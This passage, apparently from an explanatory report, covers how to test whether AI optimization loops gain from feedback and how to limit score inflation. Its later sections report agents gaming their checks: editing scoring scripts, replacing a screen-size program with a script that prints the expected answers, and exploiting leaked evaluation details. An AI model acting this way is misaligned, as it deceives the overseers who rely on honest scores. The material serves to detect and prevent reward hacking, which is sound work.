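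Very rare results also take many samples to measure. If none of 8,000 samples reaches the target, the true share is probably below 1 in 2,700, so the selection strength is probably above 11.4 bits. Finding out how far above would take many more samples.

### A loop that does not pay for itself

Suppose one independent sample in 100 reaches the target, and a loop reaches it in 63% of its runs of 20 proposals. The formula gives N ≈ 99, so 20 proposals from the loop are about as likely to reach the target as 100 independent samples. Selecting the best of 20 samples corresponds to about 4.3 bits, and selecting the best of 100 to about 6.6. Feedback therefore seems to have added 2.3 bits, a fivefold gain per proposal.

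If a proposal costs six times as much as a sample, roughly the ratio in the earlier token comparison for programs, the money for 20 proposals buys 120 samples, which have a 70% chance of reaching the target. Although the loop used its feedback well, sampling gives better odds for the same money. The two would break even if a proposal cost as much as five samples. For prompts, where scoring takes most of the tokens, the ratio is much closer to one, so the same loop would cost far less than equally effective sampling.

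A longer run can change the answer again. The second row of this table gives a hypothetical case in which the loop succeeds 95% of the time with 40 proposals.

| Proposals | Loop's success | Samples needed to match it | Samples for the same money | Their success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 63% | 99 | 120 | 70% |
| 40 | 95% | 298 | 240 | 91% |

A researcher who tested only the smaller budget would reject a loop that is worth its cost at the larger one.

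The estimate also needs many runs. If the 63% comes from 19 successes in 30 runs, the true rate could plausibly be from 46% to 78%. Across that range, the loop would match about 60 to 150 samples, which includes the break-even point of 120. Reliably telling 63% from 70% would take several hundred runs.

### Many runs, many budgets

Published comparisons usually run each method once, or at most about three times, for a fixed number of iterations. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved and colleagues tested whether this is enough to find the best method. As in their token comparison, they ran each of the three methods 40 times on each of the five tasks, with 200 iterations per run. Each run started from a different random *seed*, the number that sets a program's random choices.

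The researchers then used the logs to work out what smaller experiments would have found. For each of the 40 runs, they recorded M_i(t), the best score run i reached in its first t iterations. For every k from 1 to 40, they took the highest M_i(t) in each possible set of k runs and averaged the results. This gives the expected best score for k runs of t iterations each, without new experiments.

The ranking of two methods can change with the number of runs each is given. In a hypothetical example, method A has three runs that score 5, 6 and 10, and method B scores 8 every time. With one run each, B wins because A averages 7. With two runs each and only the better one counted, A wins because its three possible pairs have best scores of 6, 10 and 10, an average of 8.7.

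The clearest reversals were on the data-transfer task Cloudcast and the Heilbronn triangle problem. The table shows scores multiplied by 1,000 for Cloudcast and by 100 for Heilbronn, with higher scores being better.

| Method | Cloudcast, one run | Cloudcast, best of 40 | Heilbronn, one run | Heilbronn, best of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvoX | 1.19 | 1.82 | 2.955 | 3.523 |
| OpenEvolve | 1.33 | 1.52 | 2.931 | 3.388 |
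| AdaEvolve | 1.50 | 1.59 | 3.039 | 3.498 |

On Cloudcast, EvoX went from last place with one run to first with 40. Its score rose by 53%, compared with 6% for AdaEvolve, which suggests that EvoX's runs varied more and a few were excellent. On this evidence, AdaEvolve is the better choice for a single run and EvoX for 40.

Each one-run figure is an average over 40 runs, but each best-of-40 figure is the score of a single run, the best of those 40. Repeating the experiment could therefore produce a different winner, especially on Heilbronn, where EvoX leads by only 0.7%. The evidence that some methods benefit more than others from extra runs is stronger than the evidence about which method is best with 40.

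The best split of the budget also varied between methods. With 10% of the full budget on PRISM, the server-scheduling task, EvoX did best with four runs of 196 iterations and OpenEvolve with 36 runs of 22. The methods' average one-run scores on PRISM differed by less than 0.2%, so a poor split may make little difference there, but using the same split for every method could still favor one over another.

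Extra runs can also expose a faulty evaluator. On the transaction-scheduling task, two of AdaEvolve's 40 runs found the incomplete-schedule exploit described earlier. At that rate, a study with one run would have a 5% chance of finding it, and a study with three runs about 15%.

The full grid took 120,000 proposals, and Oved and colleagues acknowledge that it requires much more computing and money than a test at a single budget. Reusing logs also can't show how a method would behave if it were given a smaller iteration limit from the start. The grid compares loops with one another and includes independent sampling only as a reference line, so it can rank optimizers but doesn't measure how much any of them learns from feedback.

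### Tests on research tasks

AI developers and outside evaluators mostly want to know whether agents can speed up AI research itself. In 2024 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, released an influential early test of this called RE-Bench. It compares agents with human experts on seven open-ended machine-learning tasks, such as making a program for graphics chips faster. With two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours, spread over separate attempts, the experts scored twice as high as the agents.

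These results showed that people gained more from extra time than the 2024 agents did. They do not show how much the agents learned from feedback, because an agent's score also depends on its prior knowledge, and taking the best of several separate attempts is independent sampling, which uses no feedback.

Later tests often use the NanoGPT speedrun described earlier. One early benchmark had agents reproduce past records, which tests whether they can rediscover known improvements. Jin and colleagues instead started from the current record and compared models by the best time each found in 50 rounds. The best times from GPT-5 (174.48 seconds) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (174.78 seconds) were just over a second slower than Claude Sonnet 4's. The researchers doubted that the ranking would last, because GPT-5's programs were still getting faster while Gemini's were barely improving. A ranking by best time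 could also reverse, as rankings did in *Evolution or Illusion?*, and without an independent-sampling baseline it doesn't measure how much the feedback contributed.

A 2026 measure called the *expenditure horizon* is the budget at which an agent and human experts would make equal progress. Agents tend to do better on small budgets and people on large ones, so a higher horizon means a stronger agent. On the speedrun, each 1% improvement takes people very roughly 16 hours of work, worth about $2,500.

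Six models each tried to beat a record from March 2026, with up to $10,000 for tokens and computing. Repeat tests showed that the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were noise. Claude Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5% faster, for a horizon of $3,300, and GPT-5.5 made it about 1% faster, for a horizon of $2,300. The contest's maintainer would have accepted only 50% to 60% of these speedups, partly because some tricks were too closely fitted to the exact finishing line.

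The horizon depends heavily on the estimate of human effort. If a 1% improvement costs people $1,000, Opus 4.8's horizon falls to $120, and if it costs $10,000, the horizon rises to $14,400. The measure is therefore better for comparing models than for valuing their work. It includes the cost of experiments, which a count of proposals leaves out. But because it compares agents with people, it cannot separate the effect of feedback from the effect of repeated tries.

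Tests also stop being informative once models do too well on them. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. On a separate open-ended research task, the model focused on poorly chosen measures of success. A test that supplies the score would not reveal this weakness, because the agent doesn't have to choose what to measure.

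METR's September 2026 evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1 included Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a constrained version of the speedrun. In its November 2026 evaluation, METR judged Mythos 5.2 "a substantial step above" the earlier Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results, and strong results on the same speedrun task were a main reason. This is good evidence that the newer model is better at the whole job, but the improvement could come from better use of results, better first ideas or both.

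Developers report similar tasks in *system cards*, the documents they publish about new models. Anthropic's February 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 4.6 lists six such tasks, including speeding up programs for graphics chips, training a language model, forecasting time series and writing a compiler. On the graphics-chip task, Claude Mythos Preview later achieved a best speedup of 399 times, compared with 190 for Claude Opus 4.6. Like any best score, a best speedup can come from one lucky attempt. Mythos Preview also outperformed the best human results on all the automated research tasks, so these tasks are now of little use for finding the limits of stronger models.

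As task scores become less useful, evaluators rely more on other evidence. Anthropic's September 2026 system card cites METR's findings on Mythos 5.1 as consistent with Anthropic's own assessment. The two assessments are only partly independent, because METR relied mainly on trends in earlier models and on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview.

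OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how the company's researchers use agents in their work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October 2026 agents completed without human help an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Success rates also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

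OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents. If monitoring grew from half of the delegated tasks to 80%, with harder coding work making up the rest, the overall rate would rise from 52% to 68% with no change in the agents. The value of the median researcher's daily agent use also rose by 62% between September and October, so agents may be making more attempts or running on more expensive models. These figures indicate how useful agents are in practice, but they don't show whether an agent learns from its earlier results.

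### A better test

A test of learning from feedback should use new or disguised tasks, since Claude models did far better on standard functions they could recognize. It should then run the same model in four versions, all on the same budget in dollars, including the cost of scoring:

| Version | What the proposer reads | What it builds on |
|---|---|---|
| Full loop | Candidates with their real scores and feedback | Best candidate so far |
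| Shuffled feedback | The same, but with scores and feedback attached to the wrong candidates | Best candidate so far |
| Withheld feedback | Candidates only | Best candidate so far |
| Independent sampling | The task description | Nothing |

In the shuffled and withheld versions, the software still uses the real scores to choose which candidate to build on. The candidates must be listed in random order, because sorting them by score would reveal the ranking. Suppose the full loop succeeds in 63% of runs, the shuffled and withheld versions in 45%, and independent sampling in 70%. The model has learned something from the feedback, but spending the same budget on independent samples would have worked better. If the shuffled version did worse than the withheld one, the false feedback would be misleading the model, and the withheld version would be the fairer comparison.

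Researchers should run each version at several budgets, for example 50, 100 and 200 proposals for the loops, with at least 30 seeds, or more if the differences are small. They can take the results for the smaller budgets from the logs of the longest runs, as in *Evolution or Illusion?*, provided that the model isn't told how many rounds remain. With five tasks and 30 seeds, the three loop versions would take 90,000 proposals, fewer than the 120,000 in that study. The researchers should check the winning candidates for exploits and score them again on held-out cases. If the candidates are harnesses, they should also match the computation each one uses per task, as Ding and colleagues did in *Harness-Delta Attribution*.

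## What limits can be placed on it?

A limit on an optimizer has to hold for future runs, not only for those already measured. It can apply to how far the agent's behavior moves, how far its score can rise above its true performance, or what the agent may change. Mathematical bounds exist for the first two, but they depend on narrow assumptions. Restrictions on what the agent may change usually come without proofs, though researchers have tested several and measured some of their drawbacks.

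### How far behavior can move

The usual measure of a change in behavior is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Let π₀(y) be the probability that the original system produces output y, and π(y) the probability after optimization. Then

KL = the average of ln[π(y) / π₀(y)] over outputs drawn from π.

The divergence is measured in nats and is zero if nothing has changed. Roughly, 1 nat means that the outputs the new system produces are typically about 2.7 times as likely as they were before.

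For independent sampling, a short formula caps the divergence. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that keeping the best of n samples gives

KL ≤ ln n − (n − 1)/n.

For n = 100, this is 4.61 − 0.99, or about 3.6 nats. The true divergence can be much lower, though earlier papers treated the formula as exact. If a model answers "yes" or "no" with equal probability and the evaluator scores "yes" higher, selection can at most make every answer "yes", so the divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, however many samples the model draws. The formula is nearly exact when each possible output is very unlikely, as with long texts.

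Best-of-n selection makes any output at most n times as likely, because an output can be selected only if it is among the n samples. If a model writes a certain dangerous program once in a million attempts, the best of 100 samples will be that program at most once in 10,000 times, even if the evaluator gives it the top score.

Neither limit covers a loop with feedback. Both compare the winner with the distribution that the samples came from, and a loop changes that distribution whenever it changes the proposer's prompt. Wahi adds that one can't simply add up the divergences of successive steps, so a limit on each round doesn't give a limit on the whole run.

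### Why short prompts and small changes aren't enough

Capping the length of the prompts that a loop can write doesn't give a developer a similar figure. Wahi explains that a cap leaves a finite number of possible prompts but doesn't restrict how much any one of them changes the output. The instruction "Answer every question in French" turns nearly all of a model's answers into texts it would almost never have written before, while a page of advice that repeats what the model already does may change almost nothing.

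Developers could instead estimate the divergence directly, by comparing how probable the outputs are under the old and new prompts. This can require access that companies don't give their customers, and the estimates can be noisy for long outputs.

Even an exact figure for the divergence would not show whether a change was safe. In Wahi's example, three worthless outputs start out equally likely, and a faulty evaluator gives the second full marks. One method shifts the probabilities to 70%, 15% and 15%, which makes the overrated output less likely even though the divergence is 0.280 nats. Another shifts them to 33%, 40% and 27%, which makes that output more likely with a divergence of only 0.013 nats.

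A small divergence does limit how much worse the evaluator's errors can become. If the error on every output lies within a range of width M, the average error can change by at most

M × √(KL / 2).

For the best of two samples, this bound is 31% of M. From 20 samples on, it exceeds M and gives no useful limit, since an average can't move by more than the whole range, M.

The formula also can't help with errors that were there from the start. Wahi calculates two cases for a method that can shift the probabilities only along one line and by a limited amount. When the evaluator overrates two outputs that are rare at first, the limit helps, and the method ends with a true quality of 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1, while best-of-n with thousands of samples falls to about 0.10. When the evaluator overrates the output the model already produces half the time, the method lowers true quality from 0.31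 to 0.04 while the proxy score rises.

### How far a score can rise above true performance

Suppose a developer keeps n tasks hidden from the proposer. After each of T rounds, the loop learns a little about how a candidate did on them, such as whether it passed. Later candidates then depend on the hidden tasks, and their scores may be too high. A counting argument limits the inflation:

1. Take one candidate written before anyone drew the hidden tasks, and let each task give it a score between 0 and 1. By a standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that its average on the n tasks exceeds its long-run average by α or more is at most e^(−2nα²).
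2. Count the candidates that the loop could end with. If each round releases b bits, the loop can receive at most 2^(Tb) different sequences of messages. Once the proposer's random choices are fixed, each sequence leads to one final candidate. The possible final candidates therefore form a list of at most 2^(Tb), and this list doesn't depend on which tasks are hidden.
3. The chance that any candidate on the list has a score inflated by α or more is at most 2^(Tb) × e^(−2nα²). Setting this equal to a small probability δ and solving for α gives

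α = √[ (T b ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n ].

With probability at least 1 − δ, the final candidate's score on the hidden tasks is inflated by no more than α. The argument for this bound comes from adaptive data analysis, which studies what happens when people choose new tests after seeing the results of old ones. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues proved the general counting step in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015). Blum and Hardt applied the same reasoning to machine-learning competition leaderboards in *The Ladder* (2015).

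This table gives the bound for 50 rounds, 1,000 hidden tasks and δ = 0.05.

| What the loop learns in each round | Bits over 50 rounds | Largest inflation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0.04 |
| Pass or fail, stopping after five passes | about 21 | 0.09 |
| Pass or fail | 50 | 0.14 |
| A whole-number score from 0 to 100 | 350 | 0.35 |

If the final candidate scores 70% on the hidden tasks, its true performance could be as low as 56% after pass-or-fail feedback and 35% after numerical scores.

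Stopping after five passes lowers the bound because a long series of failures contains little information. Blum and Hardt's leaderboard uses the same fact by showing a new score only when a submission beats the team's previous best by a clear margin, and otherwise repeating the old score. Dwork and colleagues describe a method that usually only confirms that a result on the public data also holds on the hidden data, and adds random noise whenever it has to release a number.

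Competition organizers also cap the number of submissions and round the scores, practices that Blum and Hardt call poorly understood. In the formula, a cap lowers T and rounding lowers b. The cap has to count every run whose results reach the proposer. If notes carry over between ten runs of 50 pass-or-fail rounds each, the runs amount to 500 rounds, and the bound rises from 0.14 to 0.42. If the runs share nothing and the developer keeps the best final candidate, the bound barely changes.

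The bound is of little use when the hidden set is small. With 100 tasks and 50 pass-or-fail rounds, it allows inflation of up to 0.43, and lowering that limit to 0.05 would require about 7,500 tasks. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026), which applies similar reasoning to AI research agents, cites evidence that reusing a benchmark often causes less overfitting than worst-case theory predicts.

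### When the bound fails

The hidden tasks must be drawn independently from the kind of task the agent will face later. Twenty bugs from one software project, for example, may share a cause and so provide much less evidence than 20 independent tasks.

The proposer must also learn nothing else about the hidden tasks, which is harder to guarantee. A page of written feedback on failed tasks can contain thousands of bits, enough to make the bound useless, so detailed feedback has to come from other tasks. The model may also have seen a public benchmark in training, or it may find the answers in a file. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026) reports that frontier models used in search loops exploit leaked details of an evaluation even when nobody prompts them to cheat. In one type of leak it studies, the task description reveals these details.

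The bound also does not protect against a bad proxy, because an evaluator that overrates a candidate on the hidden tasks would overrate it on new tasks too.

### Demanding more evidence for each edit

Repeated testing also lets useless edits through. If a loop tests 50 useless edits and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck, the loop has a 92% chance of accepting at least one.

*SGM* (2025) describes a "statistical Gödel machine", which replaces the original Gödel machine's proofs with statistical tests. The tests share one error budget for the whole run. For example, dividing a 5% budget equally among 50 edits allows each a 0.1% chance of passing by luck. A test this strict needs about two and a half times as many tasks as a test at 5% to detect the same real improvement 80% of the time. The researchers acknowledge that the method can miss improvements and requires more testing. Their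 evidence so far comes from a short demonstration with a limited pool of edits.

*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) extends the idea to an unlimited series of edits by giving each a smaller share of the budget and rejecting edits when in doubt. The paper doesn't prove that the whole system is safe when the agent proposes its own edits, because the agent may learn to exploit any remaining weakness in the test. In experiments in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (2026), a newer rule called TRUST reached higher final scores than SGM while controlling errors across rounds. All these rules test whether an edit improves the chosen score, so they also depend on that score being a good proxy.

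### Locking the evaluator

Developers can restrict what an agent can change without estimating its behavior. In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) tested this on three machine-learning tasks. The agents could edit any file in their workspace, including the script that calculated their score, and nobody told them to cheat.

The agents tried to change the scoring script in about half of the runs. When the researchers calculated scores with a clean copy of the script outside the workspace, none of these changes affected the result. The median run took 25% to 31% longer, though control runs where the agent changed nothing took only about 2% longer.

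The tampering rate may not apply to stronger agents, because the models had only about one and seven billion parameters. Any edit to the scoring script counted as a tampering attempt, whatever its purpose. Two agent designs each ran half of the episodes, so a rate of one half could mostly reflect one design.

Scripted attacks in the same study showed that locking only the scoring script is not enough, because every attack still succeeded by reading the test data during training. Blocking only the test data also failed, because every attack then succeeded by changing the script. Blocking both stopped all the attacks.

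A locked evaluator can also exclude real improvements. For example, the fixed accuracy measure that Jin and colleagues used in the training speedrun ruled out new loss functions, which are the formulas that measure a model's prediction errors.

### Hardening the verifier

A locked evaluator can still contain mistakes. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) told three frontier models to look for shortcuts in 1,968 command-line tasks, without showing them the verifiers (the programs that check solutions). The models passed 323 of the tasks (16%) without solving them. One task required a virtual display with three screen sizes, and an agent replaced the program that reports screen sizes with a script that printed the expected answers.

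The researchers then used models to repair the verifiers. A "hacker", which can read the verifier's code, looks for an exploit, a "fixer" changes the verifier to block it, and a "solver" checks that an honest solution still passes. Fixes for one task can spread to others that use the same code.

Gemini 3 Flash played the hacker and fixer, and the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro then tested the results.

| Share that passed the verifier | Before | After |
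|---|---|---|
| KernelBench, publicly known exploits | 62% | 0% |
| KernelBench, attacks without hints | 76% | 0% |
| KernelBench, honest solutions | 98% | 0%, then 98% after a repair |
| Terminal-Bench, publicly known exploits | 50% | 39% |
| Terminal-Bench, attacks without hints | 39% | 17% |
| Terminal-Bench, honest solutions | 76% | 65% |

The first hardened KernelBench verifier stopped every attack because it rejected everything, including honest solutions. The fixer had blocked PyTorch's standard function for loading custom code. Nobody noticed because the researchers, to save compute, had replaced the solver with one stored solution that didn't use that function. After they had a model relax two of the defenses, honest solutions passed again and the attacks still failed.

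The Terminal-Bench run used a real solver and avoided such a collapse, but it still rejected more of the honest solutions and left many exploits open. Some tasks can't be verified reliably in their current form. One required the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, but in the test environment the result looks the same as an ordinary deletion.

### Checking a candidate before it becomes a parent

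*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* tests using a second agent to stop exploits from spreading. This agent reads each scored program and bars suspected exploits from becoming parents of new programs. On the 26-circle packing problem, it flagged 8% to 17% of the programs from GPT-5.2-Codex and none from a smaller model. Without the check, some programs reported scores above ten billion, while the best known packings score about 2.636.

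With the stronger model, the check used so much of the fixed token budget that the search produced about a quarter fewer candidates. The researchers credit the check with improving the search, but the best valid score in their results table was no higher with it than without it, and each setting had only two runs. The exploits were also easy to remove afterward, because no real packing can score above 3. The check would probably be more useful on a problem where an exploit raises the score by a believable amount.

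### Edit limits, approval and rollback

In Wahi's system for improving prompts, separate models diagnose failures, draft an edit and review it, but none of them can use tools or apply the edit. Before the review, simple code rejects edits that change too many instructions, add too many examples, tell the agent to read files or break the output format. The reviewer can't overrule a rejection. If the pass rate falls after an edit, the system restores the previous prompt.

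Wahi counts 13 edits or runs that these controls stopped or reversed in about 50 rounds across ten sets of tests. Six were edits that the reviewer approved but that then lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. Three told the agent to use files or commands, and two contained too many examples. Another was the broken grading prompt described earlier, though Wahi says elsewhere that only a human audit caught it.

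A *canary* exposed the leak. This is a test case whose official answer is so wrong that no honest agent should give it, and the agents that copied stored answers passed it. It requires only one extra test case, but an agent that copies selectively could avoid detection.

Checking the text of an edit takes very little compute. In one round with 100 test cases, diagnosing failures and then writing and reviewing the edit used about 15,000 tokens, while running the tests used about 45 million. Most of the compute needed for rollback therefore goes to the tests that show when to roll back, and the loop needs those tests anyway.

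Each of these controls has gaps. A limit of two changed instructions per round still allows 100 changes in 50 rounds, and one change can replace a long passage. Rollback restores the text, but it can't recall an email that the agent has already sent. A rule based only on the pass rate would not detect a drop in refusals, so safety tests need their own trigger.

Human approval could catch some of these edits, but Wahi gives no figure for how long it takes. That depends on which edits people have to read. If each review took half an hour, reviewing all 99 of AIDE²'s proposals would take about 50 hours, while reviewing only the seven that passed its tests would take three and a half. Reviewers may still not foresee what an edit will do, as in the AFlow case.

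### Checks that agents write themselves

The available evidence is a reason not to rely on an agent to write the tests for its own edits, even though this would save people a lot of work. Self-review did not reliably reduce reward hacking in coding agents, and Wahi's reviewer, which came from the same model family as the optimizer, approved six harmful edits.

In round 11 of the KernelBench experiment by Zhong and colleagues, the fixer wrote an honest test solution, found that its own defenses blocked the solution, and relaxed them. The new verifier accepted 94% of honest solutions from Gemini 3.1 Pro but only 22% of those from Claude Opus 4.7. The fixer was also a Gemini model, so its test may have resembled the solutions that Gemini models tend to write. In later rounds it copied the stricter defenses back from other tasks, and by the end the verifier again rejected every honest solution.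 Testing each version on solutions from several different models would have exposed both problems.
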